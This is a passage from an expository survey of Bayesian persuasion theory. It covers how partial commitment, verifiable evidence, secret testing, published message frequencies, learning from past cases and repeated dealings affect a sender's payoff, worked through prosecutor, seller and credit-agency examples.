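At χ = 2/3, she can no longer do this. Her influence puts 20 bad economies among the favourable reports, and she needs three good economies for each of them to keep the firm 75 percent sure that the economy is good. She therefore has to give all 60 good economies a favourable report. Only bad economies then receive unfavourable reports, so the firm stays out when it sees one. At χ = 0.7 she needs only 54 good economies, so she can give the other six the same intermediate report as 18 bad economies and win small investments in the bad ones.

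The prosecutor could not reveal any more bad news, because his policy already made the judge certain of innocence whenever it returned "innocent". Lipnowski and colleagues call a policy "show-or-best" if every message either reveals the state or leads the receiver to do what the sender likes most. If the sender's best policies under full commitment always take this form, a loss of credibility cannot help the receiver in this way. If they do not, for almost all receiver preferences there is some prior at which the receiver is strictly better off with a less credible sender. With more than two states, the receiver can even prefer a sender with no credibility to one with full credibility.

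The result shows that such cases exist, but not that distrust is good for receivers in general. Distrust also raises the firm's profit only a third of the way from 1/4 to the 1/2 it would earn with a fully credible and fully revealing report, and the firm loses the whole gain if credibility falls just below 2/3.

### The general solution

The solution for intermediate χ combines the concave closure, which gives the sender's best payoff under full commitment, with the quasiconcave envelope, which gives the sender's best payoff under cheap talk.

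The messages fall into two groups. The first contains those the sender is willing to send when she can influence the report. These must all give her the same payoff, the highest that any message gives, so the rules of cheap talk apply to this group. Messages in the second group come only from the announced policy. She can design them as freely as a committed sender could, except that none may give her a higher payoff than the first group, or she would send that message whenever she had influence. For the second group, one therefore caps the payoff graph at the first group's payoff and takes the concave closure of the capped graph.

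In symbols, let *v* be the payoff graph, μ₀ the prior, and *k* the probability of a message from the second group. Let β be the receiver's average belief after those messages and γ her average belief after the first group. Write *Q*(γ) for the height of the quasiconcave envelope at γ, and *C*(β; γ) for the height at β of the concave closure of min{*v*, *Q*(γ)}. The sender's best payoff is the maximum over β, γ and *k* of

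*k* × *C*(β; γ) + (1 − *k*) × *Q*(γ)

subject to two constraints:

*k*β + (1 − *k*)γ = μ₀

(1 − *k*) × γ(θ) ≥ (1 − χ) × μ₀(θ) for every state θ

The first constraint requires the beliefs to average to the prior. The second constraint requires the first group to be large enough in every state to hold all the influenced reports.

For the prosecutor, β = 0, γ = 0.5 and *k* = 0.4. In the innocent state, the second constraint becomes 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ (1 − χ) × 0.7, or χ ≥ 4/7. For the fully trusted leader's policy, β = 1/4, γ = 3/4 and *k* = 1/2. In the bad state, the constraint becomes 1/2 × 1/4 ≥ (1 − χ) × 1/2, so the policy is available when χ ≥ 3/4.

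The cap makes no difference in either example, because an influenced report already earns the sender her highest possible payoff. An earlier version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2019) gives an example where it does. Suppose the firm can also make a large investment, worth 10 to the leader, but will do so only if it is certain that the economy is good. A fully credible leader reveals the state and gets 10 half the time, for an average of 5. If χ is below 1, she would send any message that brought her 10 whenever she had influence, even in a bad economy, so the firm could never be certain after reading it. The cap therefore removes the payoff of 10 from the graph. With the payoffs used above, the leader's average payoff drops from 5 to 3/2 as soon as χ falls below 1.

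The same method works if credibility depends on the state, with χ(θ) replacing χ in the second constraint. For instance, an autocrat may find it easier to pressure the media when the economy is rich. For the prosecutor, the constraint then matters only when the defendant is innocent. He needs a laboratory that resists him in at least four-sevenths of those cases. It could obey him whenever the defendant is guilty, since he would want the true result anyway.

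The 2019 version finds a similar pattern when the sender addresses a whole population, as when a seller sends her product to reviewers. The sender gains from concentrating credibility in bad states. If she could buy credibility separately for each state, she would choose an institution that she could not influence in bad states and fully controlled in the others.

### When trust collapses

In both examples, the outcome drops abruptly at a threshold level of credibility. The prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60 percent to zero at 4/7, and average investment falls from 4/3 to 1 at 2/3. At these thresholds, the announced policy is already fully revealing, so the sender cannot compensate for a further loss of credibility.

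Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, every sender faces such a sudden drop at some combination of prior and credibility χ, except those who would get their favourite outcome in every state by revealing that state. These exceptions are also the only senders for whom commitment has no value at any prior.

A drop right at full credibility is much rarer. It can occur only if the receiver must rule out some state completely before she will do what the sender likes most, as with the very large investment. By contrast, the judge convicts while still thinking that the defendant may well be innocent, and the firm makes a large investment despite a 25 percent chance that the economy is bad. A few of the favourable reports can therefore be influenced without changing what the receiver does, provided that the sender makes the announced policy slightly more honest.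 Almost all finite models have this property.

The sudden drops depend partly on the receiver's sharp cutoffs. Suppose the prosecutor does not know how sure the judge needs to be, and her cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. With full commitment, he aims for a posterior of 0.6 and wins half his cases, and he can do this until χ falls to 5/7. Below that, his conviction rate falls linearly, reaching zero at 5/14, or about 0.36. At 4/7, where it dropped suddenly in the earlier example, he still wins 30 percent of his cases.

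Cliffs also depend on the sender having no control over her credibility. In the 2019 version, Lipnowski and colleagues let the sender pay for a more credible institution. A tiny price increase then never causes a large fall in her payoff, because she can buy enough credibility to stay above the threshold when that is worth the price. The receiver may gain from a higher price, for the same reason that the firm gained from a weaker bank.

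### Senders who care about the state

A researcher may want a regulator to view a drug more favourably than the data warrant, but still prefer a cautious decision to a generous one if the drug is weak, so her preferences depend on the state. Min (2017) analyses such a sender in *Essays on Information Design and Regulation*. The motivating example is researchers who are tempted to manipulate the data they report, while their audience can see which experiment they chose.

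Min developed the analysis in a 2021 article. Lipnowski and colleagues summarize it as showing that the sender is never hurt by a higher χ, the probability that the policy is followed. In a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, some commitment is also strictly better than none for both the sender and the receiver. The thesis adds that moving from partial to full commitment benefits both again, however far apart their interests are.

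In that version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants her action to match the state, and the researcher wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, say 0.7. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. With cheap talk, a gap this wide makes every message uninformative, so the regulator always picks 0.5, and her average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

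Now let χ be 3/4. The researcher announces that she will report the exact figure if it is below 2/3 and only "high" otherwise. Whenever she can influence the report, she writes "high". Half of all reports are then "high". Half of these are genuine, with an average state of 5/6, and half are influenced, with an average state of 1/2. The regulator therefore responds to "high" with an action of 2/3. No other report would lead to a higher action, and the researcher always wants at least 0.7, so she has no reason to write anything else when she can influence the report. The regulator's average squared error falls to 1/27, or about 0.037.

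The researcher gains exactly as much as the regulator. The regulator corrects for exaggeration, so her action equals the state on average under any policy. The researcher's bias therefore lowers the researcher's payoff by the same amount under every policy, and only the size of the regulator's errors varies. With full commitment, the researcher would reveal everything. That policy involves no randomization, yet commitment is valuable to the researcher. This is consistent with Kamenica and Lin's theorem, which assumes finitely many states and actions.

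Unlike the firm, the regulator would benefit from a more credible sender. With full commitment, this researcher would tell the truth, whereas the head of state hid bad news.

### Small failures of commitment

The results so far assume that the players reach the equilibrium the sender likes best. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) point out that this assumption is doubtful for a weak sender, who may be unable to steer the receiver towards that equilibrium.

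For example, at χ = 0.6 the prosecutor can win 60 percent of his cases, but there is another equilibrium in which he wins none. Suppose he announces a fully honest policy and the judge acquits whatever she reads. When he can influence the report, he then loses nothing by having the laboratory write "guilty" for the innocent and "innocent" for the guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the "guilty" reports cover 18 guilty people and 28 innocent ones, and the "innocent" reports cover 12 guilty people and 42 innocent ones, so the judge is right to acquit after either report. Announcing a different policy would not help him, because at this level of credibility he has enough influence to keep any report from justifying a conviction.

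At χ = 0.9, the prosecutor can announce a policy that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and about 30 percent of innocent ones. Out of 100 cases, the "guilty" reports then cover at least 27 guilty defendants and at most 26 innocent ones, however he uses his influence. The judge must therefore convict after a "guilty" report, so the prosecutor has the laboratory write "guilty" whenever he can, and he wins 56 cases. As χ approaches 1, the number of convictions he can guarantee approaches 60.

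*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* shows that, for almost all receiver preferences, the sender gets close to her full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium when χ is close to 1. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state.

The exceptions involve a receiver who is indifferent between two actions whatever the evidence shows. Suppose the judge can sentence a guilty defendant to life in prison or to death and regards the two as equivalent. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. His usual policy gives him an expected payoff of 0.5 if the judge chooses life and −0.5 if she chooses death. If he expects death sentences, he does best to reveal nothing. His payoff is therefore uncertain even with full commitment, and it remains uncertain after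 a small loss of credibility.

These results assume that the receiver knows the sender's policy and how likely she is to follow it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) drops the second assumption in a related contracting problem, where only the party proposing the contract knows how far she can commit herself. It also cites Bagwell's 1995 result that, in games where one player commits to an action and another responds, even slight noise in what the second player observes can eliminate the value of the first player's commitment.

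## Theory: evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A prosecutor without commitment persuades nobody, because the judge cannot tell a true accusation from a false one. Verifiable evidence, which the sender can withhold but not forge, solves this problem. The receiver must then work out what it means when the sender shows nothing.

### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and he holds a certificate that proves it. The buyer pays whatever she expects the quality to be. No rule requires the seller to show the certificate.

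1. If sellers never showed their certificates, the buyer would pay the average, 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would get more by showing his.
2. Silence then means a 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer pays 2 for it. A seller with a 3 now shows his certificate.
3. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and the buyer pays 1.5. A seller with a 2 shows his certificate.
4. Only a seller with a 1 has any reason to stay silent, and the buyer knows it.

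Economists call this *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. The seller cannot prevent it by announcing that he never shows certificates. If the buyer believed him and paid 3 without seeing a certificate, the seller would break his word whenever he had a 4 or a 5.

Full disclosure is too strong a prediction for many real cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites firms that withhold information relevant to their value, defendants who stay silent and politicians who do not release past tax returns. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) collects several reasons for incomplete disclosure from earlier work: disclosure may be costly, the evidence may prove only part of what the sender knows, or the receiver may not know what evidence the sender has.

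The last of these makes silence less damaging for a seller with a bad product. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. Suppose that 30 of 60 products are good and that a third of all tests are inconclusive. The seller shows the good results and hides the bad ones. The seller is then silent about 10 good products and 30 bad ones, so the buyer thinks a product has a 25 percent chance of being good when the seller is silent, not zero.

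### What unraveling costs the prosecutor

If the prosecutor has evidence that settles whether each defendant is guilty, and can choose whether to show it, he proves guilt in the 30 guilty cases out of 100 and the judge acquits everyone else. He wins 30 cases, compared with none under cheap talk and 60 under full commitment. Verifiable evidence therefore gives him half the gain from commitment, the half that comes from being believed when he tells the truth.

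The prosecutor cannot get the other half, the 30 convictions of innocent people. When a defendant is innocent, the prosecutor can truthfully say only "innocent" or "either innocent or guilty". If the judge convicted on the vaguer statement, the prosecutor would use it for all 70 innocent defendants, and she would be wrong to convict.

The judge, however, does better when he cannot commit. She then gives the right verdict every time, compared with 70 percent of the time when he can. Commitment therefore reduces the information she receives when evidence is verifiable, but tends to increase it under cheap talk. Experimenters have tested this contrast in the laboratory.

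Unraveling can even leave a sender worse off than if he had no evidence. When the prior probability of guilt is 0.7 and the prosecutor has no evidence, the judge convicts everyone. When he has evidence, in one equilibrium she treats silence as an admission that the defendant is innocent, and he wins only 70 of 100 cases. In another, she convicts on silence and he wins all 100, but without commitment he cannot choose between the two equilibria.

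### When the choice of test is public

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor gets back all 60 convictions if the judge can see which investigation he chose, even if he alone sees the result and may hide it. He chooses the same investigation as under full commitment and shows the result if it is "guilty". If he hides an "innocent" result, the judge still acquits, because she knows he would have shown a "guilty" one. The equivalence with full commitment holds for any preferences and any prior.

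Unraveling still forces the prosecutor to disclose everything he knows. But he has arranged to know only that the defendant belongs to a group in which half are guilty, which is enough for a conviction. Kamenica suggests that the equivalence may not be especially important, since full commitment is usually the closer description of the institutions that economists study.

In Escudé's model, the sender can still choose to stay partly ignorant, but he learns in secret. His choice of what to learn depends on what he can prove about his own belief. If the prosecutor can prove exactly how likely he believes guilt to be, he chooses the same investigation as before and wins 60 cases. If he can prove his belief only when he is certain of guilt, he learns the truth and wins 30, which is the best outcome for the judge. If he cannot prove anything more favourable than the prior, he gains nothing by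 investigating.

In that model, a certificate covers everything the sender has learned, so he cannot run a second test and hide it.

### When the sender already knows the truth

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who already knows the state, so remaining ignorant is not an option. The sender has state-independent preferences and can make any true statement, however vague. The receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, which weakens unraveling because that argument relied on a buyer who pays a little more for every improvement in quality. For example, if a judge can only convict or acquit and would convict on either a strong case or a weaker one, the prosecutor has no reason to distinguish between them.

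In an earlier version of the paper, Titova (2022) works through a case with degrees of guilt. Guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 70 percent guilty. As before, they make up 30 percent of defendants, and she convicts anyone who is at least as likely as not to be one of them. The prosecutor proves that a defendant is "at least 40 percent guilty" whenever this is true. The statement covers 60 defendants in 100, half of them above the 70 percent mark, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor gains nothing by proving more about a defendant who is 90 percent guilty, and he cannot make the statement about one who is 30 percent guilty.

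He therefore wins as many cases as he would with full commitment. In the two-state version, he had to treat identical innocent defendants differently under his best policy, which he would not do without commitment. Here, the defendants the judge would rather acquit differ from one another, and the evidence can separate those above 40 percent from those below.

Titova and Zhang prove that a sender can get his full-commitment payoff in this way if and only if some best policy meets two conditions:

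- It is deterministic, meaning that the receiver takes a single action for certain in each state.
- There is no state in which the sender would gain by revealing that state.

Kamenica and Lin's theorem for cheap talk has a condition like the first. The second condition arises because a sender with verifiable evidence can always prove the truth.

With two actions, the second condition is harmless because at least one optimal policy always satisfies it. The first matters less as the states become more finely divided. With 100 equally likely levels of guilt, the prosecutor would lose less than one conviction per 100 defendants compared with full commitment.

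With three actions, the second condition can fail. The fully trusted head of state from the investment example reported unfavourably on 15 of the 60 good economies, and the firm made only a small investment in them. A leader who had proof that her economy was good would show it and get a large investment. The firm would then invest nothing in the bad economies, and average investment would fall from 3/2 to 1.

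Random variation in the available evidence can also replace randomization by the sender, as in a variant of Titova and Zhang's model. Suppose every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones own a car like the one a witness saw. The prosecutor proves ownership whenever he can, and the judge convicts 60 people, half of them guilty.

These results rest on demanding assumptions about the evidence and the judge. Someone has to be able to certify that guilt is above 40 percent without revealing how far above. The degrees-of-guilt example also has an equilibrium with full unraveling, in which the judge convicts only the 30 defendants above 70 percent.

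### Secret tests, shown selectively

In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender starts out uninformed and tests in secret, like the school with its hidden resits. The number of tests she can run is random, and only she knows it. Under fairly general conditions, there is still an equilibrium in which she gets her full-commitment payoff.

In the leading example, a firm wants a customer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The customer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so she adopts if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is good. With full commitment, the firm uses a test that passes every good product and one in three bad ones. A pass leaves her exactly 75 percent sure, so she adopts whenever the product passes, which happens two-thirds of the time.

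Now suppose that half of all firms can run exactly one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. This is a geometric distribution with *r* = 1/2, where *r* is the chance that any given test is the firm's last. If firms repeated the commitment test as often as they could, the chance that a bad product failed every time would be

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (2/3)² + 1/8 × (2/3)³ + … = 1/2

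Half of the bad products would therefore have a pass to show. The customer's belief after seeing a pass would be 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and she would not adopt.

The firm needs a stricter test. Let *f* be the chance that a bad product passes a single test. The same sum, with 1 − *f* in place of 2/3, is (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*). For one in three bad products to end up with a pass, this must equal 2/3, so *f* = 1/5.

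| Tests the firm can run | Share of firms | Bad products with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 4 or more | 12.5% | 66% |
| All firms | 100% | 33% |

If the customer knew the firm had run only one test, a pass would leave her 1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6 sure the product was good. She is only 3/4 sure because the firm may have hidden failures. The outcome is then the same as under full commitment.

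The firm could secretly switch to a laxer test, but the customer would see which test had produced the result it showed her. She adopts only if she sees a pass on the strict test, and refuses otherwise, including when the firm shows her nothing. Arieli and Stewart call refusal a *punishing action*. Such an action must be a best response for the receiver at some belief, and in every state it must be no better for the sender than any action the full-commitment policy leads to. A punishing action always exists when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, because the sender's least favourite action under that policy meets both conditions.

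The theorem also covers senders whose preferences depend on the state, provided that a punishing action exists. Such a sender may use one test to learn the state and then choose which results from the other tests to show. In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the receiver correctly becomes more confident of a state after seeing a result that, taken at face value, is evidence against it, because she knows that the sender has probably learned the state and chosen the result accordingly.

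The main theorem requires that the sender can always run at least one test. If even a few firms could run none, some good products would have no passed test to show, and the firm's average payoff would fall below the full-commitment level. Some other senders can reach that level even if they sometimes cannot run a test. For example, the head of state's best policy gives an unfavourable report to a quarter of good economies and three-quarters of bad ones. Arieli and Stewart's formula implies that she could still get her full-commitment payoff if up to a quarter of leaders were unable to commission any study, because the firm receiving the reports could treat silence as an unfavourable one.

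### When the sender is tempted to prove more

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, by Yifan Dai, Drew Fudenberg and Harry Pei, reaches a less favourable conclusion. Their sender has state-independent preferences and runs a first test in public, as a drug company does with a registered trial. She can then run further tests in secret and show only some of the results.

Secrecy does harm only when the receiver is unsure how many further tests the sender can run. If the receiver knows that the number is three, the sender can run three worthless tests and show all three results, which proves that she is hiding nothing.

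Suppose a buyer orders 3 units if she is at least two-thirds sure that a product is good, 2 units if she is at least one-third sure, and none otherwise. The seller wants to sell as many units as possible. Of 120 products, 30 are good. With full commitment, the seller's best test returns "promising" for all 30 good products and for 60 of the bad ones. After "promising", the buyer is exactly one-third sure that the product is good and orders 2 units, so the average order is 90 × 2/120 = 1.5 units.

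Now suppose that half of the sellers can secretly run one more test, which is conclusive. A seller with a "promising" product can run it and show the result only if the product is good. This raises the order from 2 to 3 for 15 good products. The "promising" products without further proof now include 15 good ones and 60 bad ones, so the buyer is only 20 percent sure of them and orders nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow observed that a sender who has run her best test never wants to generate more information. This is true if the buyer sees every result. For a "promising" product, a public conclusive test would bring an average order of 1/3 × 3 = 1, less than the 2 the buyer orders without it. But if the seller can hide bad news and the buyer still orders 2 after silence, the average is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 7/3.

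A belief is *tempting* if it leaves open some state that the sender would gain by revealing. (The paper's term is "non-credible", which is unrelated to χ.) The main theorem applies when states and actions can be ranked so that higher states make the receiver favour higher actions, and the sender always prefers higher actions. If the sender's best test never produces a tempting belief, she can get her full-commitment payoff whatever the receiver believes about the number of extra tests. If it sometimes does, there are beliefs about that number for which she gets less than that payoff in every equilibrium.

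The proof compares senders who can run different numbers of tests. A sender with an extra test can copy the strategy of a sender without it, then use the extra test to reveal the state whenever that raises the sender's payoff. If payoffs were close to the full-commitment level, many of these added tests would each bring a sizeable gain. With enough tests, the total gain would exceed the largest possible payoff.

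For the seller above, a formula in the paper gives a best equilibrium payoff of about 1.31, compared with 1.5 under full commitment and 0.75 if she revealed everything. Without commitment, she loses a quarter of the advantage that commitment has over full disclosure. The loss is largest, at a third, when two-thirds of sellers have the extra test, and it disappears when all or none do. In extreme cases with other payoffs, a sender can lose almost the whole advantage.

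Tempting beliefs do not always cause a loss. The paper gives an example with two possible numbers of tests in which the sender still gets her full-commitment payoff. It also shows that she can get close to that payoff if the receiver is nearly certain of the number. But if the number of tests has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which she reveals everything, because the receiver can always suspect one more hidden result.

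### Where the two accounts differ

The two papers' results agree for the prosecutor and the firm selling a product. In both cases, the sender's best policy either proves the worst state or wins the action she likes most, so she has no reason to prove more. The results differ in cases like the buyer who orders 0, 2 or 3 units. Under Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, the seller still gets her full-commitment payoff in these cases, as long as she can always run at least one test.

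The public first test does not explain the difference. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei note that, apart from the result about near certainty, their findings hold without it if the sender can always run at least one additional test. A public first test mainly simplifies the favourable equilibria, because the sender can use the full-commitment test instead of finding a stricter one.

The outcome depends on how the receiver may respond to evidence she did not expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which places no restriction on her beliefs in that case. If the seller unexpectedly shows conclusive proof that a product is good, the buyer may conclude that it is bad and order nothing. This threat stops the seller from running the conclusive test. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei use a stricter concept, under which the buyer must give zero probability to any state that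 the evidence rules out. She then orders 3 units when shown proof that the product is good, so the threat fails.

The November 2026 version of Arieli and Stewart's paper adds a result for receivers who accept conclusive proof. Their theorem still holds if the receiver has a suitable punishment for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. When preferences are state-independent and the best policy is unique, this is equivalent to the policy producing no tempting beliefs, so the two papers now give the same condition.

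The condition can also hold when preferences depend on the state. Suppose a shopper wants a low price from a monopolist and chooses what evidence to show about how much he values the product. If the evidence is unexpected, the monopolist can assume the highest valuation consistent with it and charge that amount. The shopper then gains nothing from buying, so he has no reason to depart from the expected policy.

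When senders can produce conclusive proof, the stricter concept is more plausible, because a buyer has no good reason to treat proof of quality as a sign of a bad product. Arieli and Stewart point out that the two concepts would coincide if every test left some doubt about the state. A receiver could then dismiss any unexpected result, however favourable, by suspecting that the sender had hidden something worse.

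## Theory: monitoring, reputation and lying costs in place of commitment

If nobody can verify the prosecutor's messages, something else has to stop him from saying "guilty" every time. Outsiders might count his messages, future judges might remember his lies, or each misreport might leave him worse off.

### Publishing message frequencies

Many universities publish their grade distributions, and credit rating agencies publish the distribution of their ratings. Outsiders can then see how often the sender uses each message, but not how it decides who gets which. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) works out how much commitment power this gives the sender. It calls a policy *credible* if, given how the receiver responds to each message, the sender cannot gain by swapping messages across states without changing how often it uses each one. In this sense a policy is either credible or not,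 whereas χ is a probability.

Under his best policy, the prosecutor reports 60 of every 100 defendants as guilty and 40 as innocent. Suppose each judge sees the actual totals before she rules, and ignores the prosecutor if they differ from the totals he announced. He can no longer call everyone guilty, but he can still clear a guilty defendant and accuse an innocent one. He gains nothing from this swap because every conviction is worth the same to him. The policy is therefore credible, and he wins 60 cases, as many as with full commitment.

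Swaps matter more to a sender who cares about the state. Lin and Liu compare a used-car seller with a school. In both cases 30 percent of the cars or students are of high quality, and the receiver accepts one if it is at least as likely as not to be high. Both senders get the most under full commitment by passing all 30 high ones and 30 of the 70 low ones. They differ in what they get:

- The car seller gets 2 for any car she sells. An unsold high-quality car is still worth 1 to her, and an unsold low-quality car is worth nothing.
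- The school gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing an ordinary one, and nothing for a student who finds no job.

The car seller can cheat without changing how many cars pass, by failing all 30 high-quality cars and passing 60 low-quality ones. She still sells 60 cars but keeps the high-quality ones, which raises her payoff per 100 cars from 120 to 150. The school would not gain from such swaps, because each one would give a strong student's job to an ordinary student and lower the school's payoff by 1.

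With two states and two actions, a single inequality settles the matter. If a policy leads the receiver to accept some high items and reject some low ones, it is credible when

payoff(high, accept) + payoff(low, reject) ≥ payoff(low, accept) + payoff(high, reject)

For the prosecutor, a guilty defendant counts as high.

| Sender | Left side | Right side | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | Yes |
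| Prosecutor | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Used-car seller | 2 + 0 | 2 + 1 | No |

With more states and actions, the sender might gain by moving messages around a longer cycle, where the first state gets the second state's message, the second gets the third's, and so on until the last gets the first's. Lin and Liu prove that a policy is credible exactly when no such cycle raises the sender's total payoff, a condition called *cyclical monotonicity*. Checking cycles is enough because any reassignment that preserves how often each message is sent can be broken down into cycles. If the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, a cycle changes which states lead to which actions but not the sender's total payoff, so every policy that the receiver would obey is credible.

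This is a weak guarantee, however, because the published totals remove the prosecutor's reason to cheat without giving him a reason to follow the policy. He would lose nothing by picking his 60 "guilty" defendants at random, in which case the judge should acquit them all. Lin and Liu also show that large finite groups can approximate a credible outcome of their model, but that result requires the sender to strictly prefer the policy to every swap.

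### Used cars and lemons

The used-car seller cannot sell any cars under any policy. To sell one, she needs a message that makes the buyer at least 50 percent sure that it is high quality. Only 30 percent of the cars are high quality, so some low-quality cars must get a message that leaves them unsold. She would then gain by swapping one of these with a high-quality car from the group that sells. The buyer can work this out and never buys.

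The same thing happens when prices can adjust. In George Akerlof's 1970 market for lemons, only sellers know the quality of their cars. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good. A good car is worth $8,000 to her and $10,000 to buyers, and a poor one is worth $4,000 to her and $5,000 to buyers. Buyers who cannot tell them apart would pay at most $7,500, so she keeps the good cars and sells the poor ones for $5,000. If she could commit, she would reveal the quality of every car and sell them all.

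Publishing the number of cars she calls "good" does not help the seller. If buyers trusted the labels, she could switch the labels on one good car and one poor one without changing the count. She would sell the poor car for $10,000 and keep the good one, worth $8,000 to her, rather than sell it for $5,000. The pair would then be worth $18,000 to her instead of $15,000. She would gain from the same swap under any policy that sells good cars. Lin and Liu prove for a general version of this market that no credible disclosure earns the seller more than disclosing nothing.

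The sender loses nothing by having to be credible if the receiver has only two actions and both parties gain more from the higher action when the state is higher, as the school and the employer do. With more actions, this agreement may not be enough to prevent a loss. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the sender can gain only by using two messages that each mix good and bad states. A credible policy can have at most one such message, so she loses the whole benefit of persuasion.

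### Messages no worse than silence

In *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) propose allowing only policies that never require the sender to send a message that leaves her worse off than saying nothing. She is most obviously tempted to break a policy when it requires such a message. If she says nothing, the receiver acts on the prior.

In their example, a credit agency advises a lender. The lender refuses a loan if the chance of repayment is below 30 percent, makes a huge loan if repayment is certain, and otherwise makes a small one. The agency gets 10 for a huge loan, 1 for a small one and 0 for a refusal. Half of all borrowers would repay. With full commitment, the agency reveals who will repay and gets 5 on average. But each time it reports that a borrower will default, it gets 0, when it could have stayed silent and gotten 1 from a small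 loan.

Under the restriction, no message may lead to a refusal. Out of 70 borrowers, 35 of whom would repay, the agency does best by identifying 20 as certain to repay. It groups the other 15 who would repay with all 35 who would default, so the lender believes each borrower in the group has exactly a 30 percent chance of repaying and makes a small loan. The agency's average payoff is (20 × 10 + 50 × 1)/70, or about 3.6. This is less than 5 but well above the 1 it would get by staying silent.

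Under the restriction, the sender has no reason to stay silent, but may still want to send a different message from the one the policy requires. The agency, for example, would still like to call all 70 borrowers certain to repay. The prosecutor's best policy satisfies the restriction automatically, because silence already leads to an acquittal, but without commitment he would break that policy in 40 cases out of 100. The proposal therefore makes a policy easier to keep to, but does not make it an equilibrium.

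Zhang and colleagues show that in some settings, including trade between one buyer and one seller, the restriction does not reduce the sender's payoff. They also find that her payoff can be higher or lower than under Lin and Liu's condition, which only requires her to keep her message frequencies fixed. The credit agency, whose preferences are state-independent, would get the full payoff of 5 under Lin and Liu's condition. The used-car seller would gain nothing from persuasion under that condition, but her full-commitment policy never requires her to send a message that is worse for her than silence.

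### Learning the policy from past cases

The receiver cannot learn what a message means from message frequencies alone. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a sender who does follow a fixed policy, but the receiver has to infer it from past cases. She learns the true state after each case and estimates what a message means from the share of each state among past cases with that message.

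The prosecutor's usual policy does badly here because it leaves the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt after a "guilty" message. Her estimate from his record therefore falls below 50 percent almost half the time, however long the record is. After 100 past cases, his chance of winning the next one is about 32 percent instead of 60 percent. He does better with a more honest policy that accuses only 20 innocent people for every 30 guilty ones. A "guilty" message then means a 60 percent chance of guilt, so her estimate rarely falls below 50 percent, and he wins about 47 percent of the time.

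Probine and colleagues derive a general limit on the loss. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in round *k* her loss compared with a receiver who knows the policy is at most

Σ √(*p*/*k*) × *v*/*d*

with the sum running over all messages. Here *p* is the frequency of the message, *v* measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and *d* is the distance from the receiver's posterior to the nearest belief at which she would act differently. For the prosecutor's usual policy *d* is zero, so the formula gives no guarantee at all. In general, receivers learn a policy faster if it has few messages and each one clearly favours a single action.

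The number of past cases needed can grow quickly with the number of states. Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems with *n* equally likely states in which a nearly optimal policy needs many messages, all of them rare. To get within 1/*n* of the full-commitment payoff, the sender needs a record of at least on the order of *n*⁴ past cases. In a comparable game where one player commits to an action and sends no messages, about *n*³ log *n* cases are enough, because the other player has only one distribution to learn.

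They also simulated safety alerts for a city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. When they designed the alerts for people who had seen 100 past cases, two signals produced nearly all of the planner's payoff, compared with four when people knew the policy.

### Repeated dealings

Probine and colleagues assume that the sender keeps to the policy while receivers learn it. Economists often suggest that repetition also gives her a reason to do so. For example, Dughmi and Xu (2016) defend the commitment assumption in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* by arguing that commitment arises by itself when the same parties interact over a long period. Best and Quigley (2017) find in *Persuasion for the Long Run* that this is true only under narrow conditions.

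In their example, a seller meets a new customer in each period. One product in three is good, and a customer buys if she is at least 50 percent sure that her product is good. The seller gets 1 for each sale. With full commitment, he would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and sell two-thirds of the time. In a single encounter without commitment, he sells nothing. In the repeated game, customers leave reviews, and later customers see all past recommendations and reviews.

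If the reviews are accurate, customers can keep the seller honest by ignoring him for good once he has recommended a bad product. A lie then gains him one sale now and costs him a third of a sale in every later period. Let δ be the value today of a sale in the next period. Honesty pays if

δ/(1 − δ) × 1/3 ≥ 1

which requires δ to be at least 3/4. For a prior of μ₀ the threshold is 1/(1 + μ₀), or about 0.77 for the prosecutor. The less often the truth favours the sender, the more patient he has to be. An honest seller never triggers the punishment, so he sells a third of the time at no cost.

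Recommending half of the bad products is much harder to sustain. After a bad review, customers cannot tell whether the seller was following his policy or ignoring it. To be willing to recommend only half of the bad products, he must be indifferent between recommending a bad product and admitting that it is bad. Each recommendation of a bad product must therefore lose him a full future sale, even when the policy allows it. These punishments cancel everything he gains by lying, so his average payoff is 1/3, the same as if he were honest.

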